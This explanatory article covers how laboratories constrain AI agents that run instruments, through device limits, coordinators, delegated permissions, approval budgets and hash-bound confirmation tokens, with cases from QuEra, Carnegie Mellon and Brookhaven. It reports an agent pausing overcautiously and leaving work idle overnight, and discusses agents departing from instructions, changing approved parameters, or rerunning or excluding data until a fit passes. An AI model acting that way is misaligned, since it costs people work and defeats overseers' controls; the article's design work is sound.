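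OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used software to check experimental designs. Their project involved more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds, according to the news article *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%*. A person who spent one minute checking each mixture would need more than 600 hours. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the interface between GPT-5 and the laboratory used a schema written with Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data have the required fields and permitted values. Such a schema could require a known name and a volume for every reagent, and a fixed total volume for each well. A Ginkgo press release on ManufacturingTomorrow says that the company is making its Pydantic model open source, so other laboratories could adapt it.

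This kind of check ensures that a design is complete enough for the robots to carry out, but not that it is a good design. For example, GPT-5 changed the amount of water to make room for more reagents. A rule requiring a minimum amount of water might have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, and it could also have excluded an unusual mixture that worked well.

### Why a limit should hold when the model is wrong

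One reason to set limits outside the model is that even good models make mistakes, and long experiments give them many chances to do so. If an agent sent one wrong command in 10,000 on average, a run as long as AutoDNA's, with 11,382 operations, would have about a 68% chance of containing at least one.

The argument also holds only if some of these mistakes do permanent damage. A burst rotor can injure someone, and a destroyed sample may be irreplaceable. If every mistake were reversible, a laboratory could let the agent learn by trial and error.

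The assumption that the limit and the model fail independently is more doubtful. Suppose one command in 10,000 would overheat a sample, and the temperature limit is wrong on one device in 100. If these errors are unrelated, only about one command in a million would overheat a sample and get past the limit. But if an agent misread a maximum of 80 °C in the manual as 180 °C, then wrote both the limit and the commands, the limit would let the agent's mistaken commands through. This could happen with the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), because an agent can help write the drivers. A person should therefore compare each limit with the manual and test it by sending a forbidden value while the heating element is disconnected.

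To set a limit, somebody has to express the danger as something that software or a sensor can check. This is easy for temperature, speed and voltage, but harder for incompatible chemicals. Fixed code generally can't tell whether an experiment is worth doing.

Listing the limits in the model's instructions helps the agent plan experiments that stay within them, but the limits still have to be enforced separately, because a model can depart from its instructions, as GPT-4o did on AFMBench.

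#### Do limits block legitimate experiments?

The Duke gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a test, which suggests that it would wrongly reject fewer than about 0.5% of similar scripts. This is some evidence against the objection that fixed limits will block useful experiments because research often requires going beyond what anyone has tried.

However, these scripts fixed all their operations in advance. The gate rejects scripts if it detects that they use a measurement during the run to choose the next operation, such as resetting an atom only if it is in the wrong state. The simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so the simulator follows only one of the possible paths. Checking every path quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no measurements can produce more than a million paths. For experiments like these, the objection is right, and a person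 has to review the script.

Limits block less work when they depend on the equipment in use than when a single limit covers every case. A centrifuge can have a maximum speed for each rotor, and a furnace can have a maximum temperature for each type of crucible. If an experiment still needs to exceed the limit, a person who knows the machine can raise it for that run and record the reason. The agent shouldn't be able to raise it itself.

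Strict limits make sense up to a point, because wrongly refusing an experiment usually delays it only until someone reviews it, while a broken furnace can stop work for weeks. But if the gate often refuses reasonable requests, staff will be tempted to loosen all the limits or approve requests without reading them. The laboratory could use a log of refusals to find and adjust the limits that mostly block work people later approve.

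### Permitted steps that are dangerous together

Device limits work best for hazards at a single instrument. In the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), Zhu and colleagues call these class A hazards and assign them to the program that represents each instrument. Class B concerns human approval, and class C covers problems that arise only across a whole workflow. These classes are separate from LAP's safety classes S0 to S3, which rate individual operations.

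Suppose a robot puts water into a glass vial that can withstand 3 bar. A capping machine seals the vial, which is harmless at room temperature. A heating block then warms it to 150 °C. The block's temperature limit is high enough to allow this because the laboratory uses the block to dry open vials, from which the water boils away. In the sealed vial, the steam alone can reach about 4.8 bar, and the glass may burst.

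Neither machine's current limits can prevent this accident. The capping machine has no information about the next step, and the heating block has no sensor for caps. Lowering the block's limit to 100 °C would prevent it, but the laboratory could no longer dry its open vials at 150 °C.

A laboratory-wide coordinator can connect the two steps. When the capping machine finishes, the coordinator records that the vial is sealed, contains water and can withstand 3 bar. Before the robot loads the vial into the heating block, the coordinator compares this record with the requested temperature and refuses the step. It could limit sealed vials of water to 100 °C and still allow open vials to go to 150 °C.

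If the record accompanies the vial, the heating block's program can make the same comparison, as in LAP's checks on air-sensitive powders. LAP still requires a coordinator for workflows with hazards that involve several instruments at once. For example, two instruments might each release a safe amount of nitrogen, but together they could lower the oxygen in a small room to a dangerous level. An agent connected directly to one instrument has no class C protection.

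Experiment-as-Code uses a central record of the laboratory's state for the same purpose. Yang and colleagues give the example of a machine that seals plates with heat and stays hot afterwards. Even if the sealing step and the next step are both correct, a person who reaches in too soon can get burned, so the software has to enforce a cooling period. Some hazards also depend on what a sample contains. Spinning infectious material in a centrifuge can release droplets, so it may require a sealed rotor, but the centrifuge's software interface usually has no information about what is in the tubes.

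Combinations of settings can be dangerous even within one apparatus. In the Duke experiment, several laser channels can feed the same beam, and their combined power can be too high even when each is within its own limit. The gate catches this only if an operator has written a limit for the total. It also checks each script separately, so it doesn't account for settings left over from an earlier script. Wang and colleagues argue that those settings already passed their own check. That earlier check is enough for a limit on one device, but it doesn't cover the combination of an old setting and a new one.

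Someone still has to write the rules. A laboratory with 28 devices, like the A-Lab, has 756 possible sequences of two different devices, which is a lot to review one by one. It is more practical to write rules about properties of the sample, such as whether it is sealed, flammable, infectious or sensitive to air, because four properties and 28 devices give 112 cases. The coordinator relies on complete records. If a technician caps a vial by hand and doesn't record it, the coordinator will approve the heating, though a shield around the heating block would still protect people.

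### Programs that run without the model

Limits restrict what a model can do at each step, but a laboratory can also remove the model from routine operation. The agent develops a program by experimenting within the limits, people inspect and test it, and the program then runs without the model. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and tried again. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

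People can inspect the program's rules once and test them hundreds of times, as with fixed simulation workflows. Device limits and interlocks should remain in place because the program can contain mistakes too. Inspection alone may miss them, as it did when the expert overlooked errors in AutoLabs procedures.

People may also have to guide the development. At Duke, the agent designed an electrical signal to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines. It first adjusted the strength and delay of the whole signal, but the improvement levelled off because the equipment shifted each frequency by a different amount. The operator then guided the work towards correcting each frequency separately. After that, the atom kept its quantum state for about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 0.18 milliseconds without correction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent knew the necessary physics but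 didn't recognise when to change its approach.

### QuEra's laser recovery program

QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, has published the most detailed example of an agent-written program. Its computers need lasers that stay at an exact frequency, and a feedback system called a lock holds them there. A vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that the laser can then settle at a wrong frequency where it is stable and appears locked. To recover, an expert must sweep a coarse control far enough to leave this frequency, ease the laser back to the right one, and check the wavelength against an independent reference.

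Claude developed a recovery program through MHS on a separate test bed with about $0.7 million of equipment. According to noze's summary of a longer QuEra account published with Anthropic's announcement, four instances of Claude took turns. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the program, a third tried it on the laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. QuEra's engineers set the scope and reviewed the work, and a laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas.

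The older, handwritten script followed a fixed sequence of steps. Claude's version reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and chooses a matching recovery. It reports success only if one signal confirms the lock and the wavelength matches the target.

QuEra tested the program without the model on seven classes of fault, with 100 trials of each. The program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had not changed and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults. An expert takes 5 to 10 minutes. noze reports that the older script succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

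All five failures had the same cause. QuEra describes it as a condition of the test equipment rather than a mistake in the program's logic, but doesn't say what the condition was. In each case, the program correctly reported that it hadn't succeeded, and the lock was back before the next trial. The failure rate in practice will depend on how often the condition occurs.

The 700 trials may overstate how well the program copes with new problems, since noze says they used the same randomised set of disturbances as the development run. The test bed was in a working laboratory, and the program also recovered the laser all 43 times it jumped to a wrong frequency without anyone causing it. These recoveries are better evidence of how the program handles real faults, but 43 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

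#### Where the accounts differ

The 99.3% describes the test bed, not a computer that customers use, since according to QuEra's post the work took place on the test bed and the program will move to live machines next. Other descriptions are less clear. Anthropic says that the agent controlled parts of QuEra's laser system "inside its quantum machines". A press release from QuEra (2026) is inconsistent, as its introduction refers to the laser system in a QuEra quantum computer and the text below refers to a dedicated test bed.

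The accounts also differ on how long the older script took to write. According to QuEra's post and press release, four specialists wrote it in two to three weeks, while the account that noze summarises gives several months. The 58% appears only in that account, and noze doesn't say whether the older script was tested in the same trials. QuEra says the pilot itself took weeks to set up, so if its estimate for the script is right, the main gain was in reliability and recovery speed rather than development time.

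#### Tuning the lock

QuEra also had the agent improve the lock by adjusting twelve settings that affect one another. The agent tried about 12,500 combinations, and whenever one broke the lock, the system went back to the previous settings. The lock had been failing 1.6 times an hour, but with the new settings it ran for roughly 19 hours without a failure. On a separate instrument, the agent's settings matched a specialist's across most of the noise spectrum and removed a disturbance that the specialist's had left.

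This tuning procedure still needs the model, unlike the recovery program. But it produces twelve numbers, which can stay in the laser's feedback system without the model until the next tuning.

### Faults nobody tested

A fixed program can only choose from the responses its developers gave it. QuEra's program sorts disturbances into known types, so it might choose the wrong recovery for a disturbance of a new type. QuEra reports no trials with two faults at once, although seven classes of fault allow 21 pairs.

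The final check on the wavelength and the lock helps with unknown faults because it doesn't depend on the program identifying the cause. If the wrong recovery leaves the laser at the wrong frequency, the program reports a failure. But the check doesn't measure power, so without a separate power check, the program could report success when the laser had returned to the right frequency with too little power.

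Broken hardware is another limitation. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose physical faults in the laser equipment while developing the program. If a part wears out, the program may keep repeating a recovery that can no longer work. The program should stop after a fixed number of attempts, leave the equipment in a safe state and send its log to a person.

Changes to the equipment can also make old tests irrelevant. A new optical filter might move the frequencies at which the laser is stable, and a software update might change the meaning of a reading. The laboratory should repeat the tests before it lets the program run unattended again. If the program fails them, the agent can help revise it, and people need to inspect the new version as carefully as the first.

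Some work doesn't suit a fixed program. A chemist exploring an unfamiliar reaction may need to change the goal after each result, and a script that will run only once is hardly worth perfecting. An agent can stay in control of such an experiment if the limits hold regardless of what the agent does, and it can leave repeated steps, such as aligning a laser or washing a plate, to tested programs.

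## Approval and delegated authority

An agent can stay within every equipment limit and still ruin an experiment. If it runs the wrong test on a patient's only blood sample, it uses up the sample without damaging any instruments. A laboratory therefore has to decide which choices about the experiment itself the agent may make. Delegated authority is the set of decisions an agent may make without asking a person.

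### Operating a device and changing an experiment

Suppose an agent is testing a drug at several concentrations on a plate of cells. It could have any of four permissions:

- to operate the devices, for example by moving the plate to a reader and measuring it;
- to spend material, by throwing the plate away and preparing another;
- to change a parameter, such as the highest concentration;
- to redefine the experiment, for example by testing a different drug.

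*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog about the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), argues that permission to operate an instrument doesn't include permission to change the experiment. It adds that a command's name is a poor guide to its effects, since a "read" command can start a measurement that uses up material. Equipment limits only partly protect a sample. At Janelia, MHS caps the laser power so that an agent can't bleach a sample by accident, but a hundred exposures at a permitted power could still bleach it.

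### The rerun at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to automate a dose-response experiment, which measures how a signal changes with the amount of a substance. A liquid handler prepares a series of increasingly weak solutions, a robot arm carries the plate, and a plate reader measures each well. The team used a coloured dye instead of a drug to make the demonstration safe and easy to see.

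Before the run, the researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. noze reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. A system that missed a third of such faults would still have about a 9% chance of catching all six. All six also concerned whether the equipment was ready, so they don't show whether the agent would stop before changing the experiment.

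The agent then ran the series with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre. The signal levelled off at the high concentrations, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9, meaning it accounted for less than 90% of the variation in the measurements. The agent judged the fit too poor, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh one with a top concentration of 100. The new curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it without any human input.

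The agent acted within its authority, because the team had designed the workflow for the agent to evaluate the curve and adjust the range. An expert would probably have made the same choice. Still, the agent needed permission to reject a measurement, use another plate and change a parameter. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the team didn't explain in its published account how it set the limits of these permissions, such as which materials the agent could use up or when it would have had to ask for approval.

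The substance determines whether the same authority would be reasonable in another experiment. With a dye, the levelling off may only mean that the solution was too dark for the plate reader, so a lower range of concentrations gives a better measurement. A drug's effect on cells often levels off because it has reached its maximum. Pharmacologists need that plateau to estimate the drug's potency, which they usually express as the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. An agent that lowered the range to improve the fit could cut off the plateau and make the estimate unreliable, even though it would send the liquid handler the same command as it would for the dye.

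Another risk is that an agent allowed to repeat an experiment until the fit is good enough may accept a faulty assay by chance. Suppose a faulty assay has a 20% chance of producing an R² above 0.9 on each run. If the agent can try three times, the chance that at least one attempt passes is about 49%. The laboratory can limit the number of attempts and require the agent to report the ones it rejected.

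### The question at the University of Washington

At the University of Washington, the doctoral student Zihao Song used MHS to supervise quantitative PCR (qPCR), which copies a target DNA sequence by repeated heating and cooling and tracks the amount of DNA. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent follows the curve of DNA over time and recognises its pattern, but the researcher decides whether to continue the run. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C. In its one-sentence summary of the pilot, Anthropic mentions only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, which makes the agent sound more independent.

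| Permission | Carnegie Mellon | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the devices | Agent, unless a check blocks it | Agent |
| Judge the measurement | Agent | Agent identifies the pattern, researcher judges |
| Spend more material | Agent used a second plate | Not involved |
| Change the course of the run | Agent lowered the top concentration | Researcher decides when to stop |

Both laboratories used the same standard, so the difference comes from what each chose to delegate. In Washington, the agent does the tedious monitoring and a person makes the decision.

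That arrangement works only if the person answers in time. Each cycle of qPCR can at most double the amount of DNA. If a cycle takes two minutes and the researcher takes ten minutes to reply, the reaction could run five more cycles, and the sample could contain up to 32 times as much DNA as when the agent asked. The laboratory should therefore set a default, such as stopping after a fixed number of cycles if nobody has replied.

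Some messages to operators ask for physical help rather than approval. In Tetsuwan Scientific's MHS pilot, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagents, and the system sent an operator Slack messages asking them to carry the sample to a centrifuge and later to bring it back. The operator could have refused, but was being asked only to move the sample, not to judge whether it should be spun. If the laboratory wants the operator to judge that too, the message has to include what is in the tube and what could go wrong.

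### Approving steps or procedures

A laboratory can require a person to approve every step, only the hazardous steps, or a whole procedure in advance.

Approving every step soon becomes impractical. AutoDNA's longest run had 11,382 operations, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 95 hours. If one operation in a thousand were wrong, nearly every request the reviewer saw would be sound. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns that people in this position may start to approve by reflex. The essay does not measure how often this happens, but in the AutoLabs tests, an expert engineer working closely with the system overlooked missing stirring commands. Someone clicking through a long queue of requests would probably miss more.

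Waiting for approval also delays experiments. According to noze, Claude often stopped during QuEra's laser project to wait for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night because nobody was there to answer. In one part of the project, the agent carried out 363 tuning experiments in 16 unattended hours. At that pace, an eight-hour wait would mean about 180 fewer experiments. QuEra's team still preferred an agent that was too cautious to one that was not cautious enough. Losing a night of work is usually less serious than damaging equipment worth $0.7 million.

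The larger problem is that the pauses depended on the model's own judgement of risk. A model may pause before a harmless adjustment but make a harmful one without asking, and the next model may judge the same actions differently. It is safer for the laboratory to decide which actions need approval and for fixed code to block them until a person approves them.

QuEra also says people reviewed every step of the agent's work. Because the agent ran overnight with nobody present, much of this review must have happened afterwards, too late to prevent a bad adjustment to the laser.

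If only hazardous steps need approval, people get far fewer requests and can read each one properly. But this policy would have let the Carnegie Mellon rerun go ahead, since every step was harmless. The harm a step can do also depends on what is in the plate, since discarding a plate wastes little if it holds dye but could end a study if it holds the last of a patient's cells. Whoever writes the description of a liquid handler can't know which samples will be irreplaceable, so the laboratory has to record that with the sample.

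*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends approving a defined procedure and a budget in advance, and having the agent ask about any meaningful departure. For an experiment like Carnegie Mellon's, the approval could look like this:

```yaml
experiment: dose-response curve for dye A
devices: [liquid handler, robot arm, plate reader]
may_use:
  plates: 3
  dye_stock_mL: 5
may_change:
  top_concentration_ug_per_mL: {min: 50, max: 200}
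must_ask_before:
  - excluding a measurement
  - using a different substance
if_no_answer_in_30_minutes: store the plate and stop
approved_by: A. Researcher
expires: 2026-11-20 08:00
```

The rerun would be allowed, because it used a second plate and a concentration between 50 and 200. A fourth plate or a top concentration of 20 would need a person's approval. Ordinary code can count the plates and check the concentration before each command. Limits on excluding measurements are harder to enforce, because the agent could exclude one in its own analysis script. The laboratory could use a fixed program to run the analysis and check that every well is included.

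| Approval policy | The Carnegie Mellon rerun | An unusual laser adjustment at 2 a.m. | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Waits for a person | Waits until morning | Too many requests to read properly |
| Hazardous steps only | Goes ahead | Waits if the laboratory has listed it as hazardous | Misses harmless steps that change the experiment |
| Procedure with a budget | Goes ahead within the approved range and number of plates | Goes ahead within the approved range, otherwise waits | Someone has to anticipate the important departures |

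A procedure with a budget seems best for most unattended work, because it limits the loss if the agent makes poor decisions. An agent given three plates can waste at most three. The agent can also do other approved work while it waits for an answer, so one question doesn't have to hold up the whole night's work. Hazardous steps can still require separate approval. However, none of the MHS pilots compared these policies on the same task, so the argument is based on reasoning and a few examples.

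One objection is that writing such approvals adds bureaucracy to research that often changes direction. The essay argues that this burden should be compared with the laboratory's existing process, including its delays, its errors and the staff who change plates at 4 a.m. Clear permissions can make it easier for a manager to allow an overnight run. This argument is convincing for routine assays, where people already know which settings are likely to change. In an exploratory project, the permitted ranges may be little more than guesses, and the scientist may have to revise them every day.

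### Confirmation tokens

Approval is only useful if the instrument carries out what the person approved. For hazardous or irreversible operations, the proposed Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) uses confirmation tokens, which are digital proofs of approval. Zhu and colleagues tie each token to one task and to a hash of that task's parameters, which is a short code that changes if the parameters change even slightly.

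Suppose an agent wants to heat a sealed reactor to 80 °C for 30 minutes. The process could work as follows:

1. The agent submits the task, and the Instrument Agent, the program that represents the reactor, puts it on hold.
2. The operator reads the temperature and duration and approves them.
3. The operator's software creates a token that contains the task's identifier and the hash of the parameters.
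4. Before it starts the heater, the Instrument Agent calculates the hash of the actual command and compares it with the one in the token.

If the agent has changed 80 °C to 180 °C in the meantime, the two hashes differ and the heater stays off. The Instrument Agent also rejects the token if it arrives with a different task. A reply of "go ahead" in a chat window isn't tied to a specific proposal, so if the agent had proposed 80 °C in one message and 120 °C in the next, it could apply the reply to the wrong one.

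A token protects only the information that goes into the hash. If the hash covers the temperature and duration but not the sample, someone could put another vial in the reactor and the token would still be valid. Conditions can also change between the approval and the operation, so a token that an operator issues in the afternoon should expire before the night shift. The operator may also not understand the request. If the screen shows only a task number and a "Confirm" button, the operator could issue a valid token for a dangerous command.

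Requiring an exact match makes tokens awkward for experiments that adapt to their results. At Carnegie Mellon, the change from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre would have needed a new token if the dilution step required one. A laboratory can therefore use tokens for individual hazardous operations and approved ranges for everything else. LAP is still an untested design, so there is no evidence yet on whether operators would read the requests carefully.

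### Who made the decisions at a Brookhaven beamline

The most detailed record of how a scientist and agents share decisions comes from NSLS-II, Brookhaven's synchrotron. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes VISION-CC, the successor to the voice-controlled assistant VISION. A scientist sets the goals and a team of agents runs the experiment.

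The scientist mainly talks to an agent called the Team Lead, which divides the work among the others. One operates the beamline through Bluesky, one analyses the X-ray images, one chooses where to measure next, and one writes reports and draws live plots. To choose the next position, the agents use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at unmeasured positions and estimates each prediction's uncertainty. Existing scientific programs do the calculations and control the instrument. The agents set up these programs and write code around them. The link to the beamline is a separate process that a person can stop at any time.

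One scientist used the system for more than 50 active hours over three sessions to map films of tiny crystals. Setting up even a basic autonomous experiment at this beamline used to take about six hours, but with the agents it took about two. The scientist also requested 23 changes to how the experiment ran, such as a new objective or search region. The first measurement under the new settings came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the scientist gave permission to proceed.

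The researchers kept all the messages and used Claude Opus 5.5 to trace who proposed, decided and corrected what. These are the ranges across the three sessions:

| Share of the total | Scientist | Team Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Text written | Under 1% | 74–86% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| Decisions on ideas | 31–38% | 53–58% |
| Decisions on other participants' ideas | 51–55% | 35–44% |

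The two rows on decisions leave out instructions that the scientist gave and decided in the same message, so they understate the scientist's control. Even so, the Team Lead settled more than a third of the ideas that came from someone else. When those ideas came from another agent, one language model was approving another's work. A laboratory that requires human approval has to make sure a message from a lead agent doesn't count as human approval.

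The agents contributed to method and science as well as operating the equipment. Luthra and colleagues classified each idea, decision, finding and correction as either operational or concerned with method and science. Method and science accounted for 46% of these in the first session, when much of the work was setup, and 56–61% in the later sessions. As the equipment became easier to run, more of the team's work involved the experiment itself, where permissions matter most.

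#### What the scientist noticed

In one session, the Team Lead confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the program that chose the positions did not use it. In another case, the scientist wanted to study rods lying in layers and noticed that the measurements had moved towards rods standing upright. The agents then found and corrected a bias in how the program chose positions. Every instrument was working normally, so no equipment limit could have detected either problem.

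The scientist also made mistakes, including naming the wrong data folder and giving a value off by a factor of ten. The Team Lead caught both. Across the sessions, 59–68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, noticing or fixing the error. An agent should therefore be free to question an instruction before acting on it, even one from the person in charge.

Luthra and colleagues conclude that a system should accept low-risk decisions automatically and keep human approval for safety-critical actions and matters of judgement. Their examples only partly support this. The scientist found the wrong grid and the drift towards upright rods by looking at live plots, not by answering a request for approval. An agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed, so people also need a clear view of the experiment while it runs.

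The percentages are approximate because language models did most of the labelling. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the chains of events they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. All three sessions involved the same scientist, beamline and agent software, and the researchers built the system they were studying. They didn't run a session with fewer approvals for comparison, so the study describes how people and agents divided the work but can't show which division works best.

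### Who answers for an agent's actions

People and institutions have to answer for what an agent does, because the agent can't pay for a broken detector or explain itself to a safety committee. In a shared facility, several parties divide this responsibility. Staff maintain the equipment and its limits, a visiting scientist chooses the experiment, and outside companies may supply the agent and the drivers.

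Suppose an agent destroys a visitor's sample at a synchrotron by overheating it. If the driver allowed a temperature that the facility had forbidden, the people who wrote and tested the driver should answer for it. If the temperature was within the limits and the scientist had approved that range, the scientist is mainly responsible. If an operator approved the command on a screen that didn't show the temperature, the facility shares the blame for designing a request that nobody could judge. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* similarly argues that human oversight in general depends on whether the person has the relevant evidence, enough time, an understanding of the alternatives and the power to refuse.

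The essay suggests naming the responsible people before an unattended run starts. The facility should know who approved the procedure, who can give and withdraw access, who reviews departures from the plan, who can interrupt the run, and who investigates if someone later disputes the result. These roles are for each organisation to choose and are not legal categories, but assigning them would prevent a situation like QuEra's, where the agent waited for an answer and nobody was on duty to give one.

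An agent also shouldn't gain more authority through delegation than the person who started it has. A visitor who isn't allowed to change the beamline's optics can't give an agent permission to do so, and neither can a lead agent working for that visitor. Janelia trains people on its shared microscopes before they book them. Using an agent can't replace that training, so the person who starts it should be trained on every instrument it can reach.

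The EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply to AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. A safety function protects people from a machine, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone comes too close. A vision model that decides whether the arm may move near a person probably performs a safety function, but an agent that only chooses which plate the arm should fetch probably doesn't if a separate interlock protects people. Laboratories in the EU may therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep their interlocks independent of the model.

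Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight, and it plans to publish guidance on safe deployment when it makes MHS open source. This guidance could help a facility choose its limits, but the facility would still have to decide which of its staff may approve an experiment.

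## From instrument reading to trustworthy result

An experiment can fail even if the equipment works, the agent stays within its limits and a person has approved every decision. For example, a plate reader can correctly measure wells that don't contain what the scientist thinks they do. No interlock trips and no command returns an error, so somebody has to question the data to find the mistake.

### Evaporation in Tetsuwan's pipetting test

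Tetsuwan Scientific had this problem in its pilot of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). The company's software converts protocols into robot commands and needs to predict how precisely a robot will dispense a given volume. To improve these predictions, Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses across 300 types of transfer and 1,508 conditions. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, roughly a third of the variation in the data came from evaporation at the edge of the plate, not from the pipetting.

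Suppose a robot dispenses exactly 50 microlitres into each of two wells, one in the middle of a plate and one at the edge, and the edge well loses 2 microlitres before the measurement. A program that calculates the dispensed volume from the remaining volume will wrongly attribute a 4% error to the robot. If the edge wells always receive the same type of transfer, the program will also wrongly identify that type as inaccurate. Repeating the experiment with the same layout would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

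Tetsuwan knew about edge evaporation but was surprised by how large it was. The team subtracted background readings, filled the wells to a constant volume beforehand, excluded bubbles and randomised the order of the dispenses. Randomising keeps evaporation from consistently affecting one type of transfer more than others, though it doesn't stop the evaporation itself. The company says most of the work went into designing the experimental loop rather than the model that made the predictions.

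The refined model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's specification, but two accounts of the test disagree. According to the essay, Tetsuwan reports that its model won in 33 of 45 sessions that it had kept out of the training data, with p ≈ 0.003, while Anthropic reports 31 of 45 with p ≈ 0.001. noze also gives the second pair of figures. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if each session were a coin toss between the two predictions. It can be calculated from the number of wins:

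| Wins out of 45 | p, counting only wins for the new model | p, counting lopsided results either way |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 33 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |

Both published p-values fit 33 wins, not 31. The 31 is probably a slip, though only the session-by-session results could settle it. The new model comes out ahead on either count.

### Units, calibration and uncertainty

A reading needs a unit and a statement of what it measures. When Claude tuned QuEra's laser lock, noze reports, the remaining error fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, about a tenfold improvement. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* cites QuEra's report of a fivefold reduction in frequency noise. Both figures can be correct because a voltage in the feedback system and the frequency of the light are different quantities. Someone who reads only that the laser became "ten times quieter" can't tell which one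 improved tenfold.

Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a known reference to get a correction for later readings. If a balance shows 101 milligrams for a 100-milligram standard weight, it reads 1% too high, at least near that weight. Uncertainty is the range around a reading in which the true value probably lies. It comes from errors that vary from one measurement to the next and errors that stay the same.

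Hamilton's specification for a pipetting module, *What is the accuracy and precision of ZEUS X1?*, gives separate figures for accuracy (2%) and precision (0.75%) when dispensing 50 microlitres from a 300-microlitre tip. The average dispense could therefore be off by 1 microlitre, with individual dispenses scattered around that average by about 0.38 microlitres. Averaging 100 dispenses reduces the effect of the scatter tenfold, to about 0.04 microlitres, but does not reduce the 1-microlitre error, which only calibration can correct.

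The uncertainty also depends on details that are easy to leave out of a record, such as tip size. The same module dispenses 10 microlitres with an accuracy of 1.5% from a 10-microlitre tip, but 7.5% from a 1,000-microlitre tip. Hamilton measured these values by weighing the liquid at about 20 °C and 50% humidity, so they may not hold in a hot, dry room, where more liquid evaporates.

### What LAP's MeasurementResult contains

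The proposed Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) would require this information with every result. Its format, called a MeasurementResult, also includes provenance, the record of how a result was produced, including the data, software versions, settings and decisions. For one peak in a powder X-ray diffraction scan, the contents could look like this, with simplified field names and invented values:

```json
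{
  "quantity": "diffraction angle (2-theta)",
  "value": 30.00,
  "unit": "deg",
  "uncertainty": {"plusMinus": 0.02, "confidence": 0.95},
  "calibrationRef": "diffractometer 1, 2026-05-20",
  "sample": "2026-0531-A7",
  "sampleCondition": {"airSensitive": false},
  "provenance": {
    "parameters": {"start": 10, "end": 80, "step": 0.01, "unit": "deg"},
    "parametersHash": "9f2c...",
    "started": "2026-06-01 09:00",
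    "finished": "2026-06-01 09:58",
    "firmware": "4.2.1",
    "environment": {"temperature_C": 22.5, "humidity_percent": 41},
    "operatorToken": null
  },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

Another laboratory's agent can use the angle to calculate the distance between layers of atoms in the crystal, d = λ/(2 sin θ), where λ is the X-ray wavelength and θ is half the recorded angle of 30 degrees. With copper X-rays, λ is 1.5406 Å, so d is 2.976 Å, and the uncertainty of 0.02 degrees in the recorded angle becomes about 0.002 Å in d. If the record didn't name the quantity, an agent could read the unit correctly but still take 30 degrees to be θ itself, and would then get 1.541 Å, about half the correct distance.

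Suppose the laboratory later finds that the calibration of 20 May was off by 0.2 degrees. The distance is then wrong by about 0.02 Å, ten times the stated uncertainty. The laboratory can find and correct every affected result by searching for the calibration reference.

Zhu and colleagues also have the instrument's software sign the whole record but, as with LAP's InstrumentCard, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are right. Even if each of Tetsuwan's 9,143 dispenses had had a complete, signed record, the conclusion would still have been wrong, because the required fields don't include the well's position on the plate, and nobody would record that without first knowing that it matters.

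### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

An accurate measurement can also be misinterpreted, which is the central issue in a dispute about Berkeley's A-Lab. In 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns.

The claim that robots made a new, predicted compound needs different evidence for each of its parts. The predicted compound has to be able to exist, the robots have to have carried out the recipe, the powder has to be the predicted compound, and nobody can have made it before. The robots' logs can confirm only that they carried out the recipe.

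In a 2024 *PRX Energy* paper, Leeman and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One objection was that automated analysis of powder diffraction patterns was not yet reliable. Software fits a calculated pattern to the measured one, and several mixtures of compounds can fit about equally well, particularly if their peaks overlap. An experienced crystallographer would reject some fits that a program accepts.

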